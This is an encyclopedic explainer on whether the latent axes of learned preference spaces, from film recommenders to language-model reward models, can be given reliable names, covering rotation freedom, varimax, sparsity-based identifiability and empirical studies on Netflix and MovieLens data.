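# Whether the latent axes of learned human preference spaces can be interpreted

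## What a learned preference space is and what it means to interpret an axis

A learned preference space is a set of vectors that a statistical model infers from preference data, which records how people rated things or which of two options they chose. Film services build such spaces to recommend titles, and AI companies build them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to give responses that people like. Every film, person or text in the space has an embedding, a list of numbers, and the model predicts a rating or a choice by simple arithmetic on those lists. The model doesn't label the numbers, but people who look through a finished space often recognise a pattern along one of its lines, such as comedies at one end and dramas at the other, or cautious answers at one end and blunt ones at the other. Such a line is a latent axis. Interpreting it means giving it a short description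 and predicting that the description will also fit films, people or texts that nobody has looked at yet.

### From a table of ratings to vectors

Take three people who rate four films from 1 to 5. Ben has not seen the art-house drama.

| | Satire (1, 1) | Slapstick (1, −1) | Art-house drama (−1, 1) | War blockbuster (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben (−1, 1) | 3 | 1 | ? | 3 |
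| Chloe (0, −1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The numbers in brackets are the embeddings. The predicted rating is 3, the midpoint of the scale, plus the product of the person's and the film's first numbers, plus the product of their second numbers. For Ana and the satire, the products add up to 1×1 + 0×1 = 1, so the predicted rating is 4. The formula reproduces every filled cell exactly. For the empty cell, the products add up to (−1)×(−1) + 1×1 = 2, so Ben's predicted rating for the art-house drama is 5.

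Eleven ratings were enough to determine vectors that reproduce them, but the calculation doesn't name the numbers in those vectors. Most readers will want to call the first number "comedy versus drama" and the second something like "for critics versus for crowds", but those names come from somebody's knowledge of the films.

The method is matrix factorization. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, wrote the predicted rating of film i by person u as

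r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + qᵢ·pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is the person's intercept (how generous or harsh a rater they are), bᵢ is the film's intercept (how well people in general rate it), and the dot product qᵢ·pᵤ is the sum of products from the table. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average, so his estimate for *Titanic* is 3.9 before the dot product adjusts for his tastes. The toy table uses the midpoint 3 in place of μ and sets all intercepts to zero.

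A program finds the vectors by minimising the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty λ on the size of the vectors and intercepts. The penalty keeps the model from memorising those ratings. One common procedure goes through the ratings one at a time. For each rating, it computes the error e = rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ and updates the film's vector by qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e·pᵤ − λqᵢ), where γ is a small step size. It updates the person's vector in the same way. Real systems use roughly 20 to 100 numbers per vector. Koren and colleagues expected some of these numbers to measure obvious things, such as the amount of action, and others to be "completely uninterpretable".

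### From choices to a reward head

Developers of language models mostly collect a different kind of preference data. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which suits the ranking of sports teams. If the options A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

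P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap, a single score, such as 4.2, means nothing by itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

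*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed for the formula to hold for human annotators. Each response has one fixed true utility, which each annotator perceives with some personal bias. The difference between the biases on two responses follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. On this reading, disagreement between people is noise around a shared score, which is a strong assumption to make when looking for the axes along which people disagree.

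Their paper also explains why embeddings are needed. On a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to give each model its own score. But a single response to a single prompt usually appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from features of the text. If the score is linear in those features, the problem becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, a variant that dates back to 1973.

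A reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a language model on the scores, works this way. It runs the prompt x and the response y through a large network, takes the embedding φ(x,y) near the end, and applies a final linear layer, the reward head:

r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y)

In a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, φ and w each have 4,096 entries. With this score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the observed choice a probability of σ(w·δ), where δ = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected). Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that a preference is a direction in the embedding space. The model agrees with the annotator when δ points the same way as w.

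So the embedding difference δ contains everything a linear head can use to compare two responses. Whatever contributes equally to both embeddings cancels out, and this often includes much of the topic. This is why many studies look for axes in δ rather than in the embeddings of single responses.

δ does not identify which of the differences mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education. The bare Bradley-Terry model treats Brown's earlier place in the alphabet as an equally plausible reason, if the embedding encodes it. Observing many choices narrows down the possible reasons, but only where those reasons vary separately in the data.

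### Axes, directions and ways to find them

An axis is a line through the origin, made up of all the multiples of some vector v. A direction is an axis with one end chosen as positive. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each of their directions by its two ends, such as a privacy direction running from "Public" to "Private". The position of an embedding h along a direction is the dot product v·h, with v scaled to length one. To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

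Several axes together span a subspace, such as a plane, and many different pairs of axes can span the same plane. The axes of a factor model can mix without changing any prediction (rotation freedom), so ratings alone do not determine which axes to use.

Principal component analysis chooses the angle of each axis based on how the data are spread. It takes many embedding differences δ, shifted so that their mean is zero, computes their covariance matrix Σ (the average of δδᵀ), and solves Σv = ℓv. The solution with the largest ℓ gives the line along which the differences vary most. The next gives the line of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. If v solves the equation, so does −v, so someone has to decide afterwards which end of each axis is positive.

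A sparse autoencoder takes another route. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form, which first encodes an embedding h into a list z and then decodes z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(TopK(A(h − a) + b))

ĥ = Dz + c

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the vectors a, b and c until ĥ is close to h. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in the embedding space. The rebuilt embedding is a weighted sum of a few of these directions, plus the constant c. Principal component analysis uses the same few axes to describe every example. A sparse autoencoder can have more features than the embedding has dimensions, on the assumption that a large collection of texts covers many concepts while each text contains only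 a few. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A language model usually writes the feature's description by comparing texts with high and low values and identifying what the high ones have in common.

Researchers name a concept vector before they compute it. They pick a concept, such as confidence, and have a language model write some responses that are high in it and others that are low in it. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) then subtract the average embedding of the low responses from the average embedding of the high ones. The name may not fully describe the resulting vector, because the subtraction also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of responses.

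A vector of this kind can also serve to change a model. While a language model produces text, it passes a running list of numbers, its hidden state, from layer to layer. Steering, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, lay it out, means choosing a concept, computing its vector and adding the vector to the hidden state at certain layers during generation. In the notation of *VIAS* (2026), which builds each vector from responses that comply with one named value and responses that violate it, the edit is

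h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

### What an axis can describe

A reported humour axis could mean that some responses are funnier than others, that people on the whole like the funny ones, or that some people like them more than other people do. The literature uses the same vocabulary for all three, which causes much confusion.

The first is a fact about how the options differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, call such differences measurable preferences. If the two responses in every pair are equally secular or equally traditional, the data cannot reveal a preference between secular and traditional values, however many annotators there are. Principal components of embedding differences also describe the options, even when the data consist of chosen minus rejected responses. Swapping the chosen and rejected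 responses turns their difference δ into −δ but leaves δδᵀ, which determines the components, unchanged. Apart from the effect of subtracting the mean, the components would be the same if every annotator had made the opposite choice every time.

Average preference is what the reward head w captures. Movva and colleagues speak of expressed preferences, the features that help predict which response won. To get at differences between people, one can give each person u a direction of their own and split it,

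wᵤ = w̄ + dᵤ

with w̄ shared by everybody and dᵤ the personal deviation. Eldagla and colleagues fit a model of this shape and examine the population direction separately from the personal ones. An axis of disagreement is then a line along which the dᵤ spread out.

In matrix factorization with intercepts, the factors mostly describe how users disagree. Any part of pᵤ that is common to all users can move into the film intercepts bᵢ without changing any prediction, which leaves the factors to account for differences between users. A film that everyone loves may therefore have a high intercept and lie at the centre of the factor space. An axis from a film recommender and an axis from a single reward head thus measure different things, even if they have the same name.

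### Four tests of an interpretation

The most direct test is fidelity, which measures how well the description of an axis predicts where new examples fall on it. Movva and colleagues give a language model the description and a new pair of responses, and the model marks which response has more of the described quality (+1 or −1, or 0 for neither). Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the pairs' actual values on the axis, over 300 pairs. The pairs have to be new because a description written to fit certain examples will fit them.

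The examples used to test a description should also cover the whole range of the axis. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit in an image network that responds only to dogs and cats. A judge shown only the top-scoring pictures would agree that "animal" describes each one, and would never see the bears, monkeys and flamingos that the unit doesn't respond to. The check used by Movva and colleagues may likewise accept descriptions that are too broad, because it draws only pairs on which the feature is active.

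A second test measures how well an axis predicts unseen choices, which it can do very well even if its name is wrong. The test counts how often v·δ is positive on held-out pairs, where chance is 50%. For a personal direction, a fairer baseline is the direction of another person drawn at random, since a shared preference would raise both scores. When many pairs reuse the same responses, a random split puts the same texts into training and test, and a model can do well by memorizing which responses tend to win. For this reason, Eldagla and colleagues kept whole prompts out of training in their synthetic data.

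Another test is to retrain the model from a different random start, or on a different part of the data, and check whether the axis reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) count a sparse autoencoder feature as reappearing if some feature in the new dictionary has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, and they record the share of training runs in which this happens. They found that a single feature can fail to reappear even when the subspace around it does. In that case, the label was attached to an arbitrary direction within a real subspace.

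The last test is to intervene by moving along the axis and checking whether behaviour changes as its name implies. This adds little in matrix factorization, because shifting a person's vector by αv changes their predicted rating of film i by exactly αqᵢ·v. The films whose predicted ratings rise are the ones already high on the axis, so the question is again one of fidelity. In a language model, many layers lie between the edited hidden state and the finished text, so the effect of an edit can be unexpected. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. They found that few features are strongly both.

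The tests can disagree. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the humour axis is a principal component of embedding differences. On 300 new pairs, a judge given only the word "humour" nearly always picks the response that lies further along the axis. Refitting on other data gives an axis whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.95. The name looks very good on the tests so far.

Now suppose half the annotators put a weight of +1.4 on the humour axis and the other half −1.4, and consider pairs of responses that lie one unit apart on it and are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators who like jokes choose the funnier response 80% of the time and those who dislike them choose it 20% of the time, which averages to 50%. The axis is therefore useless for describing what people prefer on average, although with the right sign for each annotator it predicts 80% of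 choices correctly. Steering might fail too. Adding the direction to a language model's hidden state could produce exclamation marks and no jokes, since an embedding can encode the presence of a joke already in the text without that information affecting the words that come next.

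## Why ratings and choices do not fix the axes

The humour axis in the last example came from principal component analysis. Another method could have drawn different axes through the same space, and a model using them could have made exactly the same predictions. Preference data constrain a model's predictions, but they don't determine its axes without an added assumption.

### Rotation freedom

Suppose that all annotators share K axes and differ only in how much weight they put on each. Let the axes be the columns of a matrix V, and let wᵤ now be person u's list of K weights, so that the person's whole direction in the embedding space is Vwᵤ. Their score for a response with embedding φ is φ·(Vwᵤ). Take any invertible K×K matrix R, replace V by VR and replace every wᵤ by R⁻¹wᵤ. Then

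(VR)(R⁻¹wᵤ) = V(RR⁻¹)wᵤ = Vwᵤ

so every score, and every predicted choice, stays the same. Eldagla and colleagues give this argument for reward models, and Selke and Balke (2010), in *Extracting Features from Ratings*, give it for film ratings, where R mixes the numbers in the film vectors and R⁻¹ makes up for it in the people's vectors.

Here are two films and two viewers, first on axes for comedy and action, then on axes for comedy plus action and comedy minus action. The matrix R has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its inverse is R/2. Ratings start from a midpoint of 3.

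| | Comedy, action | Comedy + action, comedy − action |
|---|---|---|
| Farce | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Car-chase film | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Dana | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Eli | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Dana's rating of the farce | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Dana's rating of the car-chase film | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 |
| Eli's rating of the farce | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 |
| Eli's rating of the car-chase film | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 |

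Somebody who saw only the right-hand column might name its axes "light entertainment" and "jokes rather than car chases". The left-hand column describes Eli as disliking action, while the right-hand column describes him as indifferent to light entertainment but preferring jokes to car chases. Nobody could tell from his ratings which description is correct, because both predict the same ratings for every film.

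The size penalty used in training removes only part of this freedom. The ordinary squared penalty does not leave a single best solution, although Selke and Balke write that the size penalty usually does in theory. Dividing the matrix R above by √2 gives a matrix that preserves the length of every vector, so applying it changes neither the error nor the penalty.

Some penalties allow the axes to be stretched as well as rotated. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) examines one that depends only on the product of the two sets of vectors, so an axis can stretch freely in one set if it shrinks to match in the other. In the right-hand column, the two films have a cosine of 0. Multiply their first number by 3 and divide the viewers' first number by 3, and the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The films now look very similar, but the predicted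 ratings are the same. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), proves that forcing all embeddings to length one removes this stretching. Rotation is still possible because it preserves length.

### What stays fixed

In a reward model with frozen embeddings, the choice of R does not change the predictions, the subspace that the columns of V span, or each person's total direction Vwᵤ. It can change the individual columns, including their signs, scale and order. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can change a column's cosine with a concept vector without changing any prediction, limited only by the concept vector's distance from the subspace. A statement such as "column 3 is the safety axis" is therefore meaningless until its author explains how column 3 was obtained. For this reason, Eldagla and colleagues report only total directions.

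Matrix factorization constrains the axes even less, because the model learns the film vectors as well as the people's. A person's vector therefore has no direction relative to an outside frame. Only each person's predicted ratings stay fixed when the axes change. Even the zero point can move, since *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratings alone do not determine which reviewer counts as neutral.

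### Ordering by variance

The most common way to choose axes is by variance. Selke and Balke recommend singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, as a standard form for film factors. The result is unique except for the signs of the axes, unless two axes have the same variance, in which case every rotation within their plane is equally good.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) applied this rule to a two-factor model of 212.9 million ratings from Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X. The singular values, which measure spread, were fairly close, at 717 and 619, but the first axis typically moved by only 0.14 degrees when they resampled the notes 400 times.

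An axis can be this stable without following any one human concern. Variance depends on which items people rated. If a film service added a thousand horror films, its first axis could turn towards what separates horror from other films, even if no viewer's taste had changed. The rule also assumes that human concerns are perpendicular, but named concepts often are not. In the concept library of Eldagla and colleagues, the vectors for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98.

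### Simple structure and the dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1930s. They used factor analysis to explain scores on many tests by a few mental abilities, but it gave them a low-dimensional space with no preferred axes. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) gives the example of an exam whose two factors an analyst might call linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. A general ability and a second factor for being better with words than with numbers would fit the same scores equally well, just as light entertainment and a contrast could replace comedy and action.

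The psychologist Charles Spearman was among those who objected to rotating factors until they looked meaningful. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin proved that if the factors are Gaussian, all rotations fit the data equally well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi later raised the same worry, asking how the factors can be interpreted.

Louis Thurstone chose axes by looking for simple structure, the rotation that left as many zero loadings as possible, so that each test depended on few factors. As a check, he plotted the tests on every pair of factors. If most points lay along two streaks through the origin, he trusted the axes along them. If the points filled a disc evenly, he found the result unconvincing "no matter where the axes are drawn", unless an interpretation turned up that seemed right. He admitted he had no proof that a simple structure was unique.

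Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, turned this judgement by eye into a calculation. If xᵢₗ is the position of item i on axis l after a rotation, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

Σₗ [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢₗ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢₗ² )² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared positions on one axis. It is large when a few items lie far out and the rest are near zero. For the farce and the car-chase film, the fourth powers add up to 2 on the comedy and action axes. On the mixed axes, rescaled to keep lengths the same, every entry is about ±0.71 and the fourth powers add up to 1. The second term is the same in both cases, so varimax picks the comedy and action axes. But in a catalogue of only action comedies and humourless films without action, it would pick the light-entertainment axis. Varimax finds the lines along which items cluster, and viewers may or may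 not think in those terms.

Rohe and Zeng argue that rotation can still recover the true factors. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same from every angle. If the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the cloud of points has corners or streaks that show where the axes are. Varimax also needs the factors to have heavy tails, meaning a kurtosis (the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance) above the Gaussian value of 3. With unlimited data, it then recovers the factors, except for their order and signs. Rohe and Zeng prove that any factor that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has tails this heavy. Thurstone's search for zeros was therefore also a test of whether the rotation could be recovered, though he did not know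 it.

Recovering the factors takes more data the closer they are to Gaussian. Under the bound in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), halving the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) can quadruple the sample size that guarantees recovery. A bigger difficulty for preference data is that the factors may not be independent. For example, people who enjoy slapstick may also tend to enjoy car chases. Varimax still returns a tidy set of axes in that case, but without the guarantee. This argument partly settles the old dispute about rotation, which is arbitrary for some data sets and not for others, depending on properties of the factors that the analyst has to check. Even when a factor is recovered correctly, the analyst still has to interpret it, for example as "linguistic intelligence".

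### Non-negative weights and sparsity

Another approach forbids negative numbers, so that factors can only add to a rating. This rules out many mixtures, but usually not all. Suppose two films have the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two viewers have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each film combines both factors, and each viewer responds to only one. If the films instead have (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the viewers have (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), all four products are the same and nothing is negative, but now each film has only one factor and each viewer responds to both.

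The factors are unique, apart from their order and scale, if each one has at least one film that contains only that factor and at least one viewer who cares only about it. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls this condition rather strong and notes that most data sets fail it. A weaker one, the sufficiently scattered condition, requires only that the vectors spread out far enough towards the edges of the non-negative region. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives a theorem that the factors are unique if both the film vectors and the viewer vectors meet this weaker condition. With only two factors, however, the two conditions are equivalent.

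Some personalised reward models require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, but let the axes point anywhere. This constraint alone does not guarantee identifiability, although Eldagla and colleagues write that identifiability is lost without it. For example, if two axes lie at −1 and 1 on a line, a person at 1 has the weights 0 and 1. If the axes lie at −2 and 2 instead, the weights 0.25 and 0.75 put the same person in the same place. The constraint also means that a model needs a second axis, pointing the opposite way, to represent a person who dislikes what another likes.

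Sparsity, the assumption that each example involves only a few of the factors, can identify the axes. Suppose there are three factors, with at most two active in any example. Examples that use factors 1 and 2 lie on one plane, and those that use factors 1 and 3 lie on another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the axis of factor 1. The data must contain different combinations of factors, with enough examples of each to make its plane recognisable, since any two points lie on some plane through the origin. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, show that if a fixed share of the factor weights are zero, even 10%, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of factors. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data, provided the combinations are diverse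 enough.

These theorems give the best reason to treat a sparse autoencoder's features as more than a convention. But they apply only to data that are sparse in some set of factors, and only to the sparsest description of those data, which training may not find. A failure of either condition could explain why Gerasimov and colleagues saw individual features disappear on retraining while the surrounding subspace remained.

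### Outside labels

An analyst can also bring in information from outside the preference data. Selke and Balke distrust naming an axis by looking at it, because people with enough time can find a fitting label for almost anything. They propose first collecting descriptions of the films, such as genres from IMDb, and then testing whether a classifier can predict those descriptions from the film vectors.

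Using labels to find a direction avoids the rotation problem. If a rotation R mixes the axes, the direction that best separates comedies from other films changes its coordinates to match and still separates them equally well. But the analyst finds only concerns that somebody thought to label, and a direction that predicts "comedy" may actually reflect something else that comedies tend to share, such as a short running time.

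### How many axes there seem to be

Political scientists have long inferred latent axes from choices. They use legislators' recorded votes, called roll calls, to place legislators in a space where those who vote alike are close together. For the recent US Congress, one axis explains nearly all votes, and most scholars call it liberal versus conservative.

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, tested whether a single visible axis implies a single underlying concern. They simulated chambers of 101 legislators who cast 525 votes based on 1 to 20 independent issues. Depending on the chamber, the two parties differed on zero to four issues, by up to seven standard deviations. Aldrich and colleagues then ran W-NOMINATE, the standard scaling program, on each set of votes and measured how much each added axis reduced prediction errors.

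Without polarisation, one axis fitted well only when there were few true issues. With the parties three standard deviations apart, about the level of the least polarised Senate since the war, chambers with 1, 7 and 15 true issues all looked much like the real Senate, with one dominant axis. For example, if two equal parties stand three standard deviations apart on each of four issues, the variance is 1 + 4×1.5² = 10 along the line between the party averages and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The first axis therefore runs diagonally through all four issues, and the disagreements inside each party look like noise.

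On this account, the name "liberal versus conservative" may refer to whatever divides the parties at the time. Civil rights and abortion were once off the main axis and are now on it. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the parties' positions may have changed more than the way people connect these issues.

Their remedy is to scale each party separately. In the simulations, this gave roughly the right number of issues. In the real Senate from 1945 to 2010, the whole chamber looked more and more one-dimensional, but neither party did when scaled alone. They made this comparison by eye. Scaling one party also discards every vote on which it is united. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* divides up the votes instead of the voters and reaches a similar result, finding several dimensions on most major bills.

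A better rotation would not solve this problem, which remains even when an analyst keeps only one axis and has nothing to rotate. The same problem could arise with any pool of annotators who split into two camps, so analysts should refit the model within each camp before naming an axis of disagreement between them after a single concern.

### Networks that bend the axes

All the models so far combine their factors linearly. A deep network can also bend the space, which makes the problem worse. The standard example is the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Researchers hoped each number would track one cause of variation, such as an object's colour or position, and called such a representation disentangled.

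Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this. One can stretch each of two independent causes until it follows a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old one, but each new number depends on both causes. A network that reverses this mixing before drawing the image produces the same images equally often, so even unlimited images could not distinguish the two versions. Heavy tails helped varimax but do not help here, because the stretching can turn any continuous distribution into a Gaussian.

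The theorem assumes that the causes are independent, that the images come without labels, and that the process behind them could be anything. It doesn't rule out success on data with helpful structure, if the method favours the right solution. So Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of mostly artificial images with known causes. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no way to pick out the good runs without labels, which is probably a bigger problem than the theorem for anyone who names the axes of a single trained network.

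Later work avoids the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) adds a second observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. If the causes are independent once this variable is known, and their distributions change enough with it, the model can often recover each cause up to order and a rescaling of its values. In preference data, this variable might be the annotator's country, but only if tastes were independent within each country. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that such results hold in the limit of unlimited data, so practitioners cannot use them to work out how much data they need. Other proofs rely on sparsity. In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), a sparse pattern of influence rules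 out transformations that mix the causes.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) shows that causes can be identified up to order and rescaling without labels, even if they are not independent. The proof assumes that a small change in one cause always alters the data in a direction perpendicular to the effect of any other cause, that every combination of the causes' values can occur, and that the causes meet a further condition on how they interact. The paper presents this result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the two theorems are compatible because the impossibility claim allows any process to generate the data, while the new result places demanding assumptions on that process. Preference data may well violate these assumptions. Making a response more polite and making it longer both add words, so their effects on the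 text overlap, and no response can be both extremely short and extremely thorough.

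## What the factors of film and product recommenders turned out to mean

Uniqueness theorems establish when a set of axes could be recovered, but to find out what the axes of a real recommender look like, somebody has to train one and inspect it.

### The Netflix map

In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, covering about 500,000 customers and more than 17,000 titles, and offered $1 million to the first team that could predict ratings 10% better than its own system. Koren and colleagues, who were leading the contest when they published in 2009, factorized these ratings and plotted 31 titles by their values on the first two factors.

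The horizontal axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and serious comedies with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*. The vertical axis had formulaic mainstream films such as *Armageddon* at the bottom and quirky, critically acclaimed independent films such as *Punch-Drunk Love* at the top. *Kill Bill* landed in the corner where lowbrow meets independent, *The Sound of Music* in the opposite corner, and *The Wizard of Oz* in the middle. "Someone familiar with the movies shown can see clear meaning," they wrote. (Their article also has a tidier map, with one axis for male- versus female-oriented films and another for serious versus escapist ones, but they made that one up as an illustration.)

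Though persuasive, the map is weak evidence for the names. The 31 titles it shows are less than 0.2% of the catalogue, and Koren and colleagues give no rule for choosing them. Their description of the first axis also combines genre, tone, audience and the sex of the lead. A serious war film with an all-male cast fits neither end, so the description doesn't predict where it would fall.

Factorization also makes it easy to find labels for factors afterwards, because it places films close together if the same people like them, and such films usually resemble each other. The films at the far end of an arbitrary line through the space therefore tend to have something in common. Selke and Balke called the existing support for meaningful factors anecdotal, and listed the labels another team had given its Netflix factors: "Legendary", "Typical for men", "Romantic" and "NOT Monty Python".

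The two axes are also a small part of the model. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were neighbours on the map, and only the third factor separated them. Koren and colleagues kept improving predictions by adding factors, up to 1,500 in the largest models, and expected some factors to have no interpretation.

### Predicting the factors from descriptions

Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, started from outside descriptions, as Selke and Balke had recommended. They worked with MovieLens 20M, a public set of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 people. They described each film with data from IMDb, such as its genres, and with storytelling conventions from the TV Tropes website. For each factor j, they trained a function fⱼ to predict the film's number on that factor from its description aᵢ. They then put the predictions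 back into the recommender:

r̃ᵤᵢ = Σⱼ pᵤⱼ fⱼ(aᵢ)

This "shadow model" keeps the person's vector pᵤ and differs from the original only in where the film's numbers come from. To explain a recommendation, Datta and colleagues replace one part of the film's description, such as the genre, with a random value and measure how much the predicted rating changes on average. This produces a list of influences, such as "science fiction" for a *Star Trek* film, without anyone having to name a factor.

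Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the film, predicted the factors better than weighted sums did, so the factors were not simple totals of genres and keywords. The best combination used 50 factors and trees up to five questions deep. Datta and colleagues plot the errors without listing them, but they give numbers for a test on simulated people whose tastes they knew. They scored how closely the recovered influences matched the true tastes, with 1 as a perfect match, and compared this with the match to partly scrambled tastes.

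| Simulated tastes | Factors | Match to true tastes | Match to partly scrambled tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 profiles | 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 8 profiles | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 profiles | 15 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

With ten taste profiles, the method could hardly distinguish a person's real tastes from half-wrong ones. The explanation step was probably not the cause, because the method recovered the tastes perfectly when Datta and colleagues built a factorization by hand that encoded them directly. They suggest that ordinary training had failed to learn the right model. If so, some of the reasons behind the ratings were missing from the factors, and even a perfect reading of the factors would not have revealed them.

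### Directions for words such as "funny"

A film's genre and director are on record, but viewers disagree about which films are funny, violent or thought-provoking. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) looked for these "soft attributes" in embeddings of 50 numbers trained only on the MovieLens ratings. Its labels for the attributes were 465,000 tags that viewers had attached to films.

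Suppose a viewer tagged ten films and called three of them "violent". The method treats the other seven as less violent for that viewer, which gives 3×7 = 21 pairs. It then finds the direction v along which the film tagged "violent" lies further out than the other film in as many pairs as possible, across all viewers. The method compares films only within one viewer's tags, which allows for viewers who agree that one film is more violent than another but disagree about whether either is violent enough to tag.

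On held-out tags, these directions ordered an average of 80% of pairs correctly across 164 common tags, compared with 50% by chance. "Sci-fi" reached 90.5%, "action" 89.9% and "funny" 77.5%. The split was fairly lenient, because a film could appear in both training and test data if different viewers had tagged it. Göpfert and colleagues included a good control, a made-up tag for films released in an odd-numbered year. Its direction scored 50.5%, so a tag with no bearing on taste does not automatically get a direction that works.

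Some words mean different things to different people, as when "funny" means slapstick to one viewer and dry political satire to another. The method therefore sorts viewers into groups, fits one direction per group, moves each viewer to the group whose direction best fits their tags, and repeats the fitting and moving until the groups stop changing. Göpfert and colleagues tested it on artificial words with known senses. For example, they replaced the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" with a single tag, "funny", so that each viewer used it in one of three senses.

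| Tag | One direction for everyone | Separate directions by group |
|---|---|---|
| Odd release year | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Horror (genre) | 79.0% | 83.3% |
| "Funny" (parody, satire or dark humor) | 70.5% | 87.4% |
| "Relationship" (family, friendship or love story) | 63.4% | 84.0% |

The artificial words gained 17 to 21 percentage points. The meaningless tag gained 9, a rough estimate of the improvement that comes from flexibility alone.

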